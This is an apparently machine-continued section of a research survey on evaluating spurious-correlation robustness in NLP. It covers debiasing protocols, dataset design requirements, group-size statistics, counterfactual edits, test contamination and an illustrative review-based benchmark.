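The advice has not been tested on text. Bell and colleagues left CivilComments out because the only other text benchmark was MultiNLI, which they had judged invalid. Applying the rule would require a collection of text benchmarks whose K values all come from the same base model. Until one exists, the safer reply to the objection is to report each benchmark separately and describe the shortcut it tests, so that readers can judge which one resembles their problem.

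### If a fixed test becomes a target

Another objection is that researchers will optimise for whatever the protocol measures. After enough papers have used the same test set, the published methods may be those that happen to suit its examples.

Liao and colleagues report that even a decade of reuse has caused little or no overfitting on popular benchmarks, including ImageNet, the reading comprehension dataset SQuAD and more than 100 Kaggle competitions. Methods that improved on the old test examples also improved on new ones of the same kind.

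The evidence only partly answers the objection for spurious correlations, where the main danger is that a method relies on knowing the shortcut. A researcher who knows that HANS tests word overlap can give less weight to training pairs with high overlap, without looking at any HANS pairs. The method would do equally well on fresh HANS pairs but still fail on a shortcut that its designer did not expect, as happened with methods tuned to the arrangement of VQA-CP. A protocol would need at least one test with a shortcut that the method's designers don't know about while developing it.

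### If spuriousness depends on the use

A third objection is that no protocol can determine which correlations a model should ignore, because that depends on what the model is used for. Bell and colleagues similarly note that the benchmarks they study may rely on ideas of spuriousness that are appropriate only in some contexts. Their own three requirements can't settle the matter. CelebA meets them all, yet they believe nobody should use it for benchmarking, because it links hair colour to a binary gender label that annotators assigned from photographs.

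The choice of groups alone can change a score considerably. Li, Liu and colleagues scored the same predictions from one ordinarily trained speech model using five definitions of the groups. Worst-group accuracy was 62.0% when they grouped recordings by emotion and the speaker's sex, and 52.6% when they grouped them by emotion and four age bands. Part of the difference arises because the age bands create 24 groups instead of 12, so at least one is more likely to have a very low score.

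A protocol can require benchmark developers to name the feature they consider spurious, explain why it shouldn't determine the answer and publish the exact rule that assigns examples to groups. It doesn't have to decide what counts as spurious for every use, because people can compare results on the benchmarks whose explanations they accept and disregard the rest.

### A check for fake-news and sarcasm datasets

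Haroon proposes a simpler check that needs no group labels. It compares text lengths across labels, trains a model on each of two datasets and tests it on the other, and counts how often the model predicts each label. In the test on the two Urdu news corpora, a model trained on the corpus without a length difference between labels reached an F1 score of 0.771 on the other corpus, while the model trained on that other corpus labelled nearly everything in the first as fake.

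The English results show that comparing article lengths is not enough to detect dataset bias. In the ISOT dataset, fake articles average 429 words and real ones 395, a difference that raises little concern. But all the real articles come from Reuters, and a simple classifier based on word frequencies gets a perfect score. A multilingual language model trained on ISOT was 50.1% accurate on WELFake, a collection from four sources. This transfer test revealed a problem that the length comparison would have missed, although it can't show that the Reuters style caused the failure.

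Elsewhere in the paper, Haroon recommends a different third step, repeating the test with length controlled. Haroon tried this by limiting articles in the first Urdu corpus to 50 words, and F1 on held-out articles fell only from 0.929 to 0.922. This doesn't rule out a length shortcut, because real articles in that corpus average 35 words and the shortened fake articles may still be longer than most of them. Haroon also did not test the resulting model on the second corpus, where the original model had failed.

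The paper also shows why a protocol has to define its scores. Haroon gives a macro F1 of 0.005 for the failed Urdu transfer. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the two labels, which the published counts and accuracy imply were about 0.67 for fake articles and 0.005 for real ones, so it should be about 0.34. The model did fail, but the published score makes the failure look worse than it was. All the experiments used one base model and one random seed, and the paper gives conflicting accounts of whether one of the sarcasm experiments was completed. The check is useful as a quick first screening, but the evidence for it is preliminary.

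### What a minimal protocol has to fix

A protocol for comparing debiasing methods on text would need rules on at least the following points:

1. The shortcut. Each benchmark names the feature, gives the reason for treating it as spurious and publishes the word list or program that defines the groups.
2. The data. The rules state which examples are for training, for choosing settings and for the final test. They also say whether a method may train on the validation data, as CHORD does.
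3. The base model. Every method uses at least one model in common, and the researchers train their own ERM baseline with the same program.
4. The tuning budget. Every method, including ERM, gets the same number of attempts, such as SubpopBench's 16.
5. The choice of the final model. Researchers name the score and data they use, and they evaluate on the challenge set only after making the choice.
6. The number of runs. Each run repeats the whole procedure with a new seed, and papers report the spread along with the mean.
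7. The scores. Papers report accuracy on ordinary test data and on every group or label, calculated with a shared program. They don't combine different benchmarks into one average.
8. Knowledge of the shortcut. Each result states what information about the shortcut the method or its designers used.

The rule on what prior knowledge a method may use is the hardest to write, because papers classify methods differently. Korakakis and colleagues put GroupDRO and DFR in one category, methods that require prior information about which examples fit the shortcut. Li, Liu and colleagues separate the two, because GroupDRO needs group labels for the training data and DFR needs them only for the validation data. The difference in labelling effort can be large if people have to label hundreds of thousands of comments. It is almost zero for negation in MultiNLI, where anyone who knows the cue can label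 every example with a short word list.

The source of the information about cues matters as well as the amount. Ravuru and Srivastava ran DFR on CivilComments with groups based on cues from four sources. Worst-group accuracy was 64.8% with the ten words most associated with a label, 68.2% when those words also had to pass statistical tests, 65.1% with untested suggestions from a language model and 71.8% with UNMASK's patterns. With PoE, the single words did better than UNMASK's patterns. A comparison of two debiasing methods that use different lists of cues is therefore partly a comparison of the lists.

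A workable rule would sort methods into four levels according to what they use: no information about the shortcut, a description of it, group labels for the validation data, or group labels for all the data. Evaluators would compare methods only within a level and give them all the same description or labels, if any. A method's level would depend on the most informative data its designers used at any stage. For example, InterpoLL needs no group labels for training, but it would not belong in the first level if its designers had chosen its settings by their effect on HANS scores.

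## What a new dataset would need to contain

Each existing text benchmark has a weakness that better planning could have avoided. HANS has 30,000 items but only 30 templates, the worst group in MultiNLI has 87 examples, and FEVER-Symmetric has 712 pairs per version. Designers of a new dataset would do better to choose the cues, groups and sizes before collecting any text.

Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, proposed four criteria for benchmarks of language understanding. A good score should mean that a model does the task well on all the relevant kinds of text. The labels should be correct and unambiguous. The test set should be large enough to detect differences that matter. The benchmark should also reveal harmful social biases and not reward them. They believed that no benchmark for a difficult, broad task met all four.

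Bowman and Dahl prefer test data from the same source as the training data. A benchmark for spurious correlations can't fully follow this advice, because it needs test examples where the correlation fails. It should therefore supplement an ordinary test set rather than replace it.

The problems with earlier benchmarks suggest seven requirements:

| Requirement | Reason | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
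| A written list of features that should not decide the answer | Definitions of "spurious" conflict | Expert time and people's judgements of edited texts |
| A label for every listed feature on every item | Errors put items in the wrong group | Low for words, high for style and concepts |
| Training sets at several correlation strengths | Reliance can rise sharply as a correlation strengthens | Extra training runs |
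| Tests with the correlation kept, removed and reversed | Scores on misleading items alone are ambiguous | Items for every combination of cue and label |
| Several shortcuts at once, some undisclosed | Designers can tailor methods to a known cue | Evaluators have to run the methods themselves |
| Word, syntax, style and concept cues | Models may resist one kind and use another | Rewriting and checking |
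| Private or renewed test items | Models may have trained on public ones | New items in every round |

### Why not remove every correlation?

Schwartz and Stanovsky argue that trying to remove every correlation between features and labels, instead of listing the spurious ones, either leaves shortcuts in place or removes what a model should learn.

Their first example is a training set of four short reviews. "Very good" and "not bad" are positive, while "very bad" and "not good" are negative. As in Eisenstein's four sentences, no single word predicts the label, but a model can memorise the word pairs and will then label "not very good" as positive because it contains "very good".

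A second example is the XOR function, whose value is 1 if exactly one of two digits is 1. The pair determines the value, though neither digit alone helps predict it. If designers add examples until each pair occurs equally often with both values, a model can no longer learn the function from the pairs. In the same way, balancing every combination of words up to the length of the longest text would leave nothing to learn.

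Balancing would also remove the default assumptions that Schwartz and Stanovsky think a reader needs. For example, in 2022 a sensible answer to "who is the president of the U.S.?" was Joe Biden, unless the question was about 2019 or the television series *The West Wing*.

Some researchers describe an arms race in which designers filter datasets more aggressively and larger models then solve them. On two tests of common sense, scores rose from 47% to 93% (HellaSwag) and from 79% to 90% (WinoGrande), usually within a year or two. These gains don't prove that the newer models found subtler shortcuts, since better language understanding would also raise the scores.

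The argument is convincing against balancing everything, but a benchmark doesn't have to do that. Schwartz and Stanovsky accept that balancing can remove some spurious correlations and improve generalisation, and they think it is desirable, though limited, for social biases. Designers can follow Eisenstein's advice and balance only features that the label doesn't depend on, such as an actor's name. Balancing a test set also leaves the training data unchanged, so a model can still learn useful defaults.

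Even balancing a few chosen features can fail. Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, studied joint balancing, which gives each combination of label Y and feature Z the weight

w = P(Y) P(Z) / P(Y, Z)

If two labels are equally common and a cue matches the label in 90% of examples, weighting the matching examples by 0.25/0.45 (about 0.56) and the others by 0.25/0.05 (5) makes the label and the cue independent in the weighted data.

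Schrouff and colleagues trained models to tell whether a handwritten digit was above or below 5, with red or blue noise as a spurious cue. Balancing the data raised worst-group accuracy from 38.0% to 83.6%. When they added a second cue, a green cross, and left it unbalanced, worst-group accuracy was only 55.5%. In a third version, the colour of the noise depended partly on the digit itself, and worst-group accuracy after balancing was 0%.

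They also tested BERT on predicting whether shoppers found a review helpful, with meaningless suffixes as the cue. On data like the training data, accuracy was 65.8% without joint balancing and 57.4% with it, which they consider a large loss. But the higher score was partly due to the suffixes. On reviews where the suffixes carried no information, the balanced model was slightly more accurate, at 58.3% against 55.8%.

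Schwartz and Stanovsky's alternatives include richer training contexts, such as sarcasm and negation, and models that can decline to answer. They gave a sentiment classifier the sentence "To my great surprise, the movie turned out different than what I thought." It doesn't reveal whether the writer was pleased, but the classifier labelled it positive with 99.99% confidence. Dataset designers could add a cue to ambiguous sentences like this one and see whether the prediction changes, since nothing else in the text favours either label.

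### Listing and labelling the features

For each feature, the written list should give an exact rule for recognising it and a reason why it shouldn't decide the answer. The list should also say whether the feature is irrelevant, like a director's name, or necessary but insufficient, like "not", because the two kinds need different tests.

People can check the list by labelling pairs of texts that differ only in the feature. If the label stays the same in 190 of 200 pairs, the estimate is 95%, with a margin of error of about 3 points. In the other pairs, the feature may matter in that context, or the task itself may be unclear. Bowman and Dahl note that reasonable people disagree about whether "Ed ate a burrito" entails "Ed ate a sandwich", and cite research that found significant ambiguity in 20% of the examples from several entailment datasets. If ambiguous items are more common in one group,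 the model's accuracy will be lower in that group even if it doesn't use the cue.

A list of cues made in advance will miss accidental ones. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *ShortcutLens*, describe such a case in SpaCE2021, a Chinese test of spatial reasoning. Its makers took sentences from novels and essays, replaced words such as "inside" with words such as "outside", and asked people whether the result made sense. Simple models then reached human-level scores, which the makers considered unreasonable for such a difficult task. Designers should therefore run simple classifiers on a dataset before releasing it.

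Jin and colleagues measure each suspected shortcut by its coverage, the number of examples that contain it, and its productivity, the share of those examples that have the label it suggests. Since deleting the affected examples can create new shortcuts, designers would need to repeat the search after every round of deletions.

Each item also needs a label for every listed feature. A program can easily detect a word, but people or a language model have to judge style and concepts, and labelling errors distort results most in small groups. Suppose a cue matches the label in 9,000 of 10,000 texts and 10% of the feature labels are wrong. The group in which the cue supposedly contradicts the label will then contain 900 correctly assigned texts and 900 misplaced ones. If the model's true accuracy is 95% where the cue helps and 60% where it misleads, its measured accuracy in that group will be 77.5%.

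### Training sets and a crossed test set

A model may ignore a cue that correlates weakly with the label but rely on one that correlates strongly, so a benchmark needs versions of the same training texts with different correlation strengths. It also needs a control version in which the cue is unrelated to the label.

Reif and Schwartz (2023), in *Fighting Bias with Bias*, give evidence for including very strong correlations. They trained RoBERTa-large on MultiNLI after removing the examples that contradicted common patterns. To find these examples, they clustered the texts' representations in a smaller model, RoBERTa-base. RoBERTa-large's accuracy on such examples in the test data was 50.5%, compared with 71.9% when it was trained on the full dataset. Training on a random subset as large as the filtered one also gave 71.9%, so having less data did not cause the fall.

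Returning a fifth of the counter-examples to the training data closed about half the gap, but returning more helped much less. Two existing remedies, applied without returning any counter-examples, raised accuracy only to 50.7% and 51.4%. A benchmark should therefore report the number of counter-examples in its training data along with the correlation strength.

Designers don't have to write separate test sets with the correlation kept, removed and reversed. A single test set can contain every combination of label and cue in equal numbers. If A₁ is a model's accuracy where the cue matches the label and A₀ its accuracy where the cue doesn't, its accuracy on data where the cue matches with probability q is

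A(q) = q A₁ + (1 − q) A₀

With an A₁ of 95% and an A₀ of 60%, accuracy is 91.5% if the correlation stays at 90%, but falls to 77.5% if the correlation disappears and to 63.5% if it reverses to 10%. The formula assumes that the labels are equally common and the texts are otherwise similar. It works for accuracy but not for F1, which isn't a simple average over groups.

### Several shortcuts at once

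A dataset with only one spurious cue can't show whether suppressing that cue makes a model rely on another. Including several cues reveals this, but leaves very few training examples that contradict them all. The table shows the expected number of such examples among 10,000 training examples with the same label, if each cue independently matches the label 90% of the time.

| Cues | Match all cues | Contradict exactly one | Contradict all cues |
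|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 8,100 | 1,800 | 100 |
| 3 | 7,290 | 2,430 | 10 |
| 4 | 6,561 | 2,916 | 1 |

With two cues, only 100 training examples per label contradict both. A method that gives more weight to rare groups would have to learn from those few examples, some of which may be mislabelled or unusual. The test set therefore needs many more examples that contradict both cues than a random split would provide.

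The cues should also differ in kind, because a model may resist one kind and rely on another, as the Llama models did with place names and style on Go Emotions.

Some cues should be secret, so the evaluators would have to run each submitted method on hidden training data themselves. This takes more work than publishing the data, and each cue stays secret only until someone identifies it from the results or the data.

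### How large the groups should be

For an accuracy p and a desired margin of error m, the number of items needed in a group is approximately

n = 1.96² p(1 − p) / m²

At 70% accuracy, a 95% margin of ±3 points requires about 896 items (3.84 × 0.21 / 0.0009). The table gives the margins for other sizes at the same accuracy.

| Items in the group | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| 87 (worst group in MultiNLI) | 9.6 points |
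| 448 | 4.2 points |
| 712 (one version of FEVER-Symmetric) | 3.4 points |
| 896 | 3.0 points |
| 2,017 | 2.0 points |
| 8,067 | 1.0 point |

Comparing two models on the same items is more precise than comparing them on separate sets, because only items that one model gets right and the other gets wrong affect the difference in scores. If these make up a share d of the n items and the two scores are close, the margin of error for the difference is about 1.96√(d/n). With 896 items and a d of 20%, that is 2.9 points, compared with 4.2 points for two separate sets of 896 items.

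Worst-group accuracy also needs a correction for sampling error. If a model's true accuracy is 70% in each of eight separate groups of 896 items, the lowest measured accuracy will be about 2.2 points below that on average. Reporting accuracy for every group makes this easier to notice.

Two labels and four yes-or-no cues give 32 combinations, which would need 28,672 items at 896 each. Most questions concern one cue at a time, however, and 112 items per combination, or 3,584 altogether, still provide 896 items for each pairing of a label with one value of one cue. Estimates for specific combinations would be less precise, since 112 items give a margin of error of 8.5 points.

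A test set needs more items when models are very accurate. Bowman and Dahl say that detecting an improvement from 98% to 98.1% requires about a hundred times as much data as detecting one from 80% to 81%, although both remove 5% of the errors. The usual formula for two independent samples gives a factor of about 12, because measured accuracy varies less when it is close to 100%. Either way, a test set of a few thousand items would be too small.

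Labels are the main expense. Bowman and Dahl estimate that labelling an NLI example takes at least 45 seconds and writing one takes at least a minute. At $15 an hour, writing 500,000 examples and labelling each ten times would cost over $1 million. Schwartz and Stanovsky recommend spending less on training sets and building larger test sets. This suits a benchmark that tests for shortcuts, which needs reliable labels mainly in the test data.

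### Minimal edits by people

A contrast set is a group of similar texts around one original, each with its own correct label. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020) defines it as a sample from

{(x′, y′) : d(x, x′) < ε}

Here x is the original text, x′ is an edited text with the label y′, d measures the distance between them, and ε is the largest distance allowed. A model is consistent on a contrast set only if it labels every text in the set correctly.

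Contrast sets are suitable for testing whether a model relies on shortcuts because edits can change the cue without changing the label, or the label without changing the cue. The number of texts per set has to be fixed because a model is consistent on a set only if it gets every text right, which is harder in larger sets. If a model gets each text right 90% of the time and its errors are independent, it will be consistent on 66% of sets with four texts but only 35% of sets with ten.

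Bowman and Dahl see expert edits of this kind as a promising way to repair crowdsourced data, but warn that experts tend to concentrate on phenomena that researchers already study. Another option they mention is paying crowdworkers a bonus for avoiding overused words, which improved the NLI dataset OCNLI without greatly restricting what people wrote.

Counterfactually augmented data uses similar edits for training. Writers change an example just enough to reverse its label, and the model trains on both versions. This is meant to teach the model to rely on what differs between the two versions and ignore what they share.

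For NLI, *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) reports that the edited examples helped, but no more than the same amount of ordinary data, and could make models less robust on challenge examples. Because editing an example takes about as long as writing a new one, the paper finds no obvious value in crowdsourcing edits for training under current procedures.

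*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) suggests why such data can be ineffective. If writers always change "eating" to "drinking", a model may learn to look only at verbs and miss a change from "two children" to "three children". Joshi and He proved that, in a simplified linear model, editing gives worse results than not editing if the edited features carry less than about 77% of the genuine signal.

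RoBERTa was trained on 1,400 SNLI examples at a time, either ordinary ones or pairs with one type of edit. The table shows its accuracy in per cent on four types of edit.

| Training data | Word replaced | Words inserted | Number or quantity changed | Negation changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary examples | 75.2 | 74.9 | 74.4 | 69.3 |
| Word replacements | 79.7 | 68.6 | 69.9 | 66.0 |
| Insertions | 67.8 | 79.3 | 66.3 | 55.0 |
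| Phrase replacements | 77.1 | 76.4 | 71.3 | 66.8 |

Training on word replacements or insertions improved accuracy on the same type of edit but lowered it on the other types shown. Joshi and He also found that the crowdsourced edits strengthened the word-overlap and negation biases in the NLI data. A benchmark can still use such edits in its test set, as long as its builders include many types and check the edited texts for new cues.

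### Filtering and automatic edits

Adversarial filtering starts with a large pool of examples and keeps those that a chosen model gets wrong. In a related approach, people write examples to fool a model. Bowman and Dahl object that examples on which current models fail don't necessarily make a good test. Filtering can remove whole parts of a task that the chosen model already handles, so no one would notice if a later model were bad at them.

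A test built from one model's errors can favour models that make different errors, even if they are no more accurate overall. Suppose two models each answer 800 of 1,000 questions correctly and their errors are independent. On the 200 questions the first model got wrong, it would score 0% and the second would score about 80%.

Reversing a known correlation avoids this problem if the designers choose items by their features rather than by a model's mistakes. Reif and Schwartz's automatic splits are a compromise, because they use a model to select difficult examples, but these come from the original dataset and include all its labels. The selected examples made up 13% to 21% of each test set, so a dataset with 2,000 test items would yield about 260 to 420.

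Language models can produce edits much more cheaply than people, but the quality varies. In sentiment experiments, *Unlock the Potential of Counterfactually-Augmented Data in Out-Of-Distribution Generalization* (2023) found that handwritten edits helped models generalise more than two automatically generated sets did. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022) reported better results from freer rewriting than from minimal edits, also for sentiment.

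Freer rewriting may help training by adding variety, but a test of one cue should change as little else as possible, because any other change could also explain a different prediction. The safest use of a language model is therefore to propose edits for people to check. It should rewrite both the version with the cue and the version without it, because otherwise traces of the rewriting could reveal which is which.

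### Finding shortcuts from real errors

Designers who choose cues in advance may overlook those that current models use. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) starts from models' mistakes instead. Its benchmark, SpuriVerse, uses multiple-choice questions about images, but the procedure could be adapted to text.

GPT-4o answered 55,911 questions from existing benchmarks and got 11,225 wrong. It then suggested features that might have caused these errors, such as an umbrella that made a sunny scene look rainy. Human reviewers accepted 194 of the remaining 1,717 candidates. Their check was important because the prompt had presented a spurious correlation as the most likely cause.

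For each remaining question, an image generator produced ten scenes with the suspected feature and ten without it, all with the same correct answer. Yang and colleagues kept a question if at least one of three models was at least 30 points less accurate with the feature present. This left 124 shortcuts, about 1% of the original errors. The 3,880 images cost only $310.40, although people also had to check that they matched their descriptions.

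Ten images per version are too few for a reliable decision. If a model answered half the questions correctly and a feature had no effect, the feature would still pass the 30-point test 13% of the time. With three independent models, it would pass on at least one 34% of the time. 64% of the candidates passed, so chance can't explain most of the shortcuts but may explain some. Testing the selected features again on new images would remove many of the false ones.

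The best of 15 models scored 37.9% on the original 124 questions, below the 40.7% expected from guessing. Scores were low partly because the questions were selected from those GPT-4o had answered wrongly, and other models tend to make similar mistakes. On the generated images with the misleading feature, OpenAI's o4-mini scored highest at 51.5%, compared with its 82.0% on ordinary questions from the same benchmarks.

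After fine-tuning on some of the shortcuts, Llama 3.2 11B's accuracy rose from 41.6% to 80.0% on original questions with shortcuts it had not seen, but fell from 73.4% to 56.8% on ordinary questions. Yang and colleagues suggest that the model learned to look beyond the dominant cue in general. It may also have learned to reject the most obvious answer, which is always wrong in SpuriVerse. The benchmark should have included questions where the obvious answer is right, and a text version could easily include them.

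### Keeping test items out of training data

A model that trained on the test items can get them right without understanding them. *In Benchmarks We Trust ... Or Not?* (Gevers, De Marez and colleagues, 2025) surveys evidence that popular tests such as HellaSwag and TriviaQA appear in common training corpora. This leakage can happen during the original training, fine-tuning or updates based on users' conversations.

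Leakage can also hide a shortcut. Suppose a model's accuracy on new texts is 95% where a cue helps and 60% where it misleads. If the model has memorised 30% of the test items in each group, its scores rise to 96.5% and 72%, and the gap shrinks from 35 points to 24.5. The model would look more robust even though its behaviour on new texts had not changed.

Gevers and colleagues list private test sets, encryption, restrictive licences and continual renewal as possible protections, each of which has limits. Testing a commercial model on private items means sending them to its developer, so the evaluators need an agreement that the developer won't store them. New items chosen because a current model fails on them may stop representing the task. Small changes to names or numbers can accidentally change the correct answer.

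Renewing the dataset also takes more than putting new words into old templates, because a model can learn the templates, as may have happened with CLADDER. Evaluators should collect new texts by the original procedure and compare scores on the old and new items. With 896 items in each set and accuracy around 70%, they could detect a difference of about 4 points. A larger drop on the new items would suggest leakage, provided that people find both sets equally difficult.

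### An illustrative design

The following design is only an example. Nobody has built it, and a pilot study might change the cues or sizes. The task is to decide whether the writer of a product review would buy the product again. The four public cues are:

| Kind | Cue present | Cue absent |
|---|---|---|
| Word | The review contains "actually" | It doesn't |
| Syntax | It opens with a subordinate clause, such as "When the box arrived" | It opens with a main clause |
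| Style | Formal | Casual |
| Concept | It mentions a relative, such as "my aunt" | It mentions no relative |

The designers publish their reasons for considering each cue irrelevant and test them on 200 edited pairs per cue. They then select 20,000 existing reviews for training, 10,000 per label, and 2,000 for choosing settings. A language model rewrites each review in both styles and with both kinds of opening, which gives 88,000 texts. A program adds the word and a sentence about a relative where needed. Human writers supply these sentences, and those in the test set mention relatives that never appear in training.

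The same reviews supply nine training sets:

| Training sets | Cues linked to the label | Share of reviews where each cue matches |
|---|---|---|
| 1 control | None | 50% |
| 4 with a single cue | One public cue each | 90% |
| 3 with all public cues | Four | 70%, 90% or 98% |
| 1 secret set | Two undisclosed cues | 90% |

Each method trains six times on each set, 54 times in total. In three runs, a cue's presence correlates with "would buy again", and in the other three it correlates with "would not". This keeps an existing association, such as one between formal language and criticism, from always helping or always hurting the model.

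A private test set of 3,584 newly written reviews covers the public cues, with 112 reviews for each of the 32 combinations of label and cues. Another 3,584 reviews test the two secret cues, with 448 for each of the eight combinations. Both sets contain 896 reviews for every pairing of a label with one value of one cue. For each public cue, the designers also edit 400 test reviews so that only the cue changes. If 10% of predictions change after the edits, the margin of error on that figure is 2.9 percentage points.

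Five people label every test review and edited version, and two others check the cues in each. At Bowman and Dahl's minimum times and $15 an hour, writing and checking these texts would cost about $13,300. This estimate excludes fees, rejected reviews, the pilot study and checks on the training data. Reviews take longer to write than single sentences, so the actual cost could be several times higher.

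Before releasing the dataset, the designers check four things:

1. Ordinary training at 90% produces a model that does clearly worse where the cue misleads, while the control model does not.
2. A classifier that sees only the public or secret cues scores about 50% on the corresponding test set.
3. People are about equally accurate in every group.
4. Word counts and simple classifiers find no other strong cues.

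Developers may use the public training sets and the reviews for choosing settings, which have the same correlations as the training data. The evaluators then run the finished method on the secret set without further tuning. Otherwise, the rules follow the minimal protocol described earlier. For every method, the evaluators report:

- accuracy for each label with each cue present and absent, next to the results of ordinary training and of the control model
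- accuracy with each correlation kept, removed and reversed, calculated from those groups
- how often changing only the cue changes the prediction, and in which direction
- the mean and spread over the six runs, with separate results for public and secret cues
- what the method's designers knew about the cues

For the private test, the evaluators give prompted models eight solved examples instead of training them. In one condition, a cue matches the label in all eight examples, and in another it is unrelated to the label. The evaluators also test reviews without the cue, to separate a learned association from distraction. Each year they replace both secret cues and a third of the private reviews, and publish the retired items so that others can check the labels.

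Six runs would still be too few to distinguish methods with similar accuracy. If accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of 4 points, the standard error of the difference between two methods is 2.3 points, so a lead of less than about 5 points would be inconclusive. Doubling the number of runs would reduce the standard error to 1.6 points, but adding test reviews would not reduce it much.
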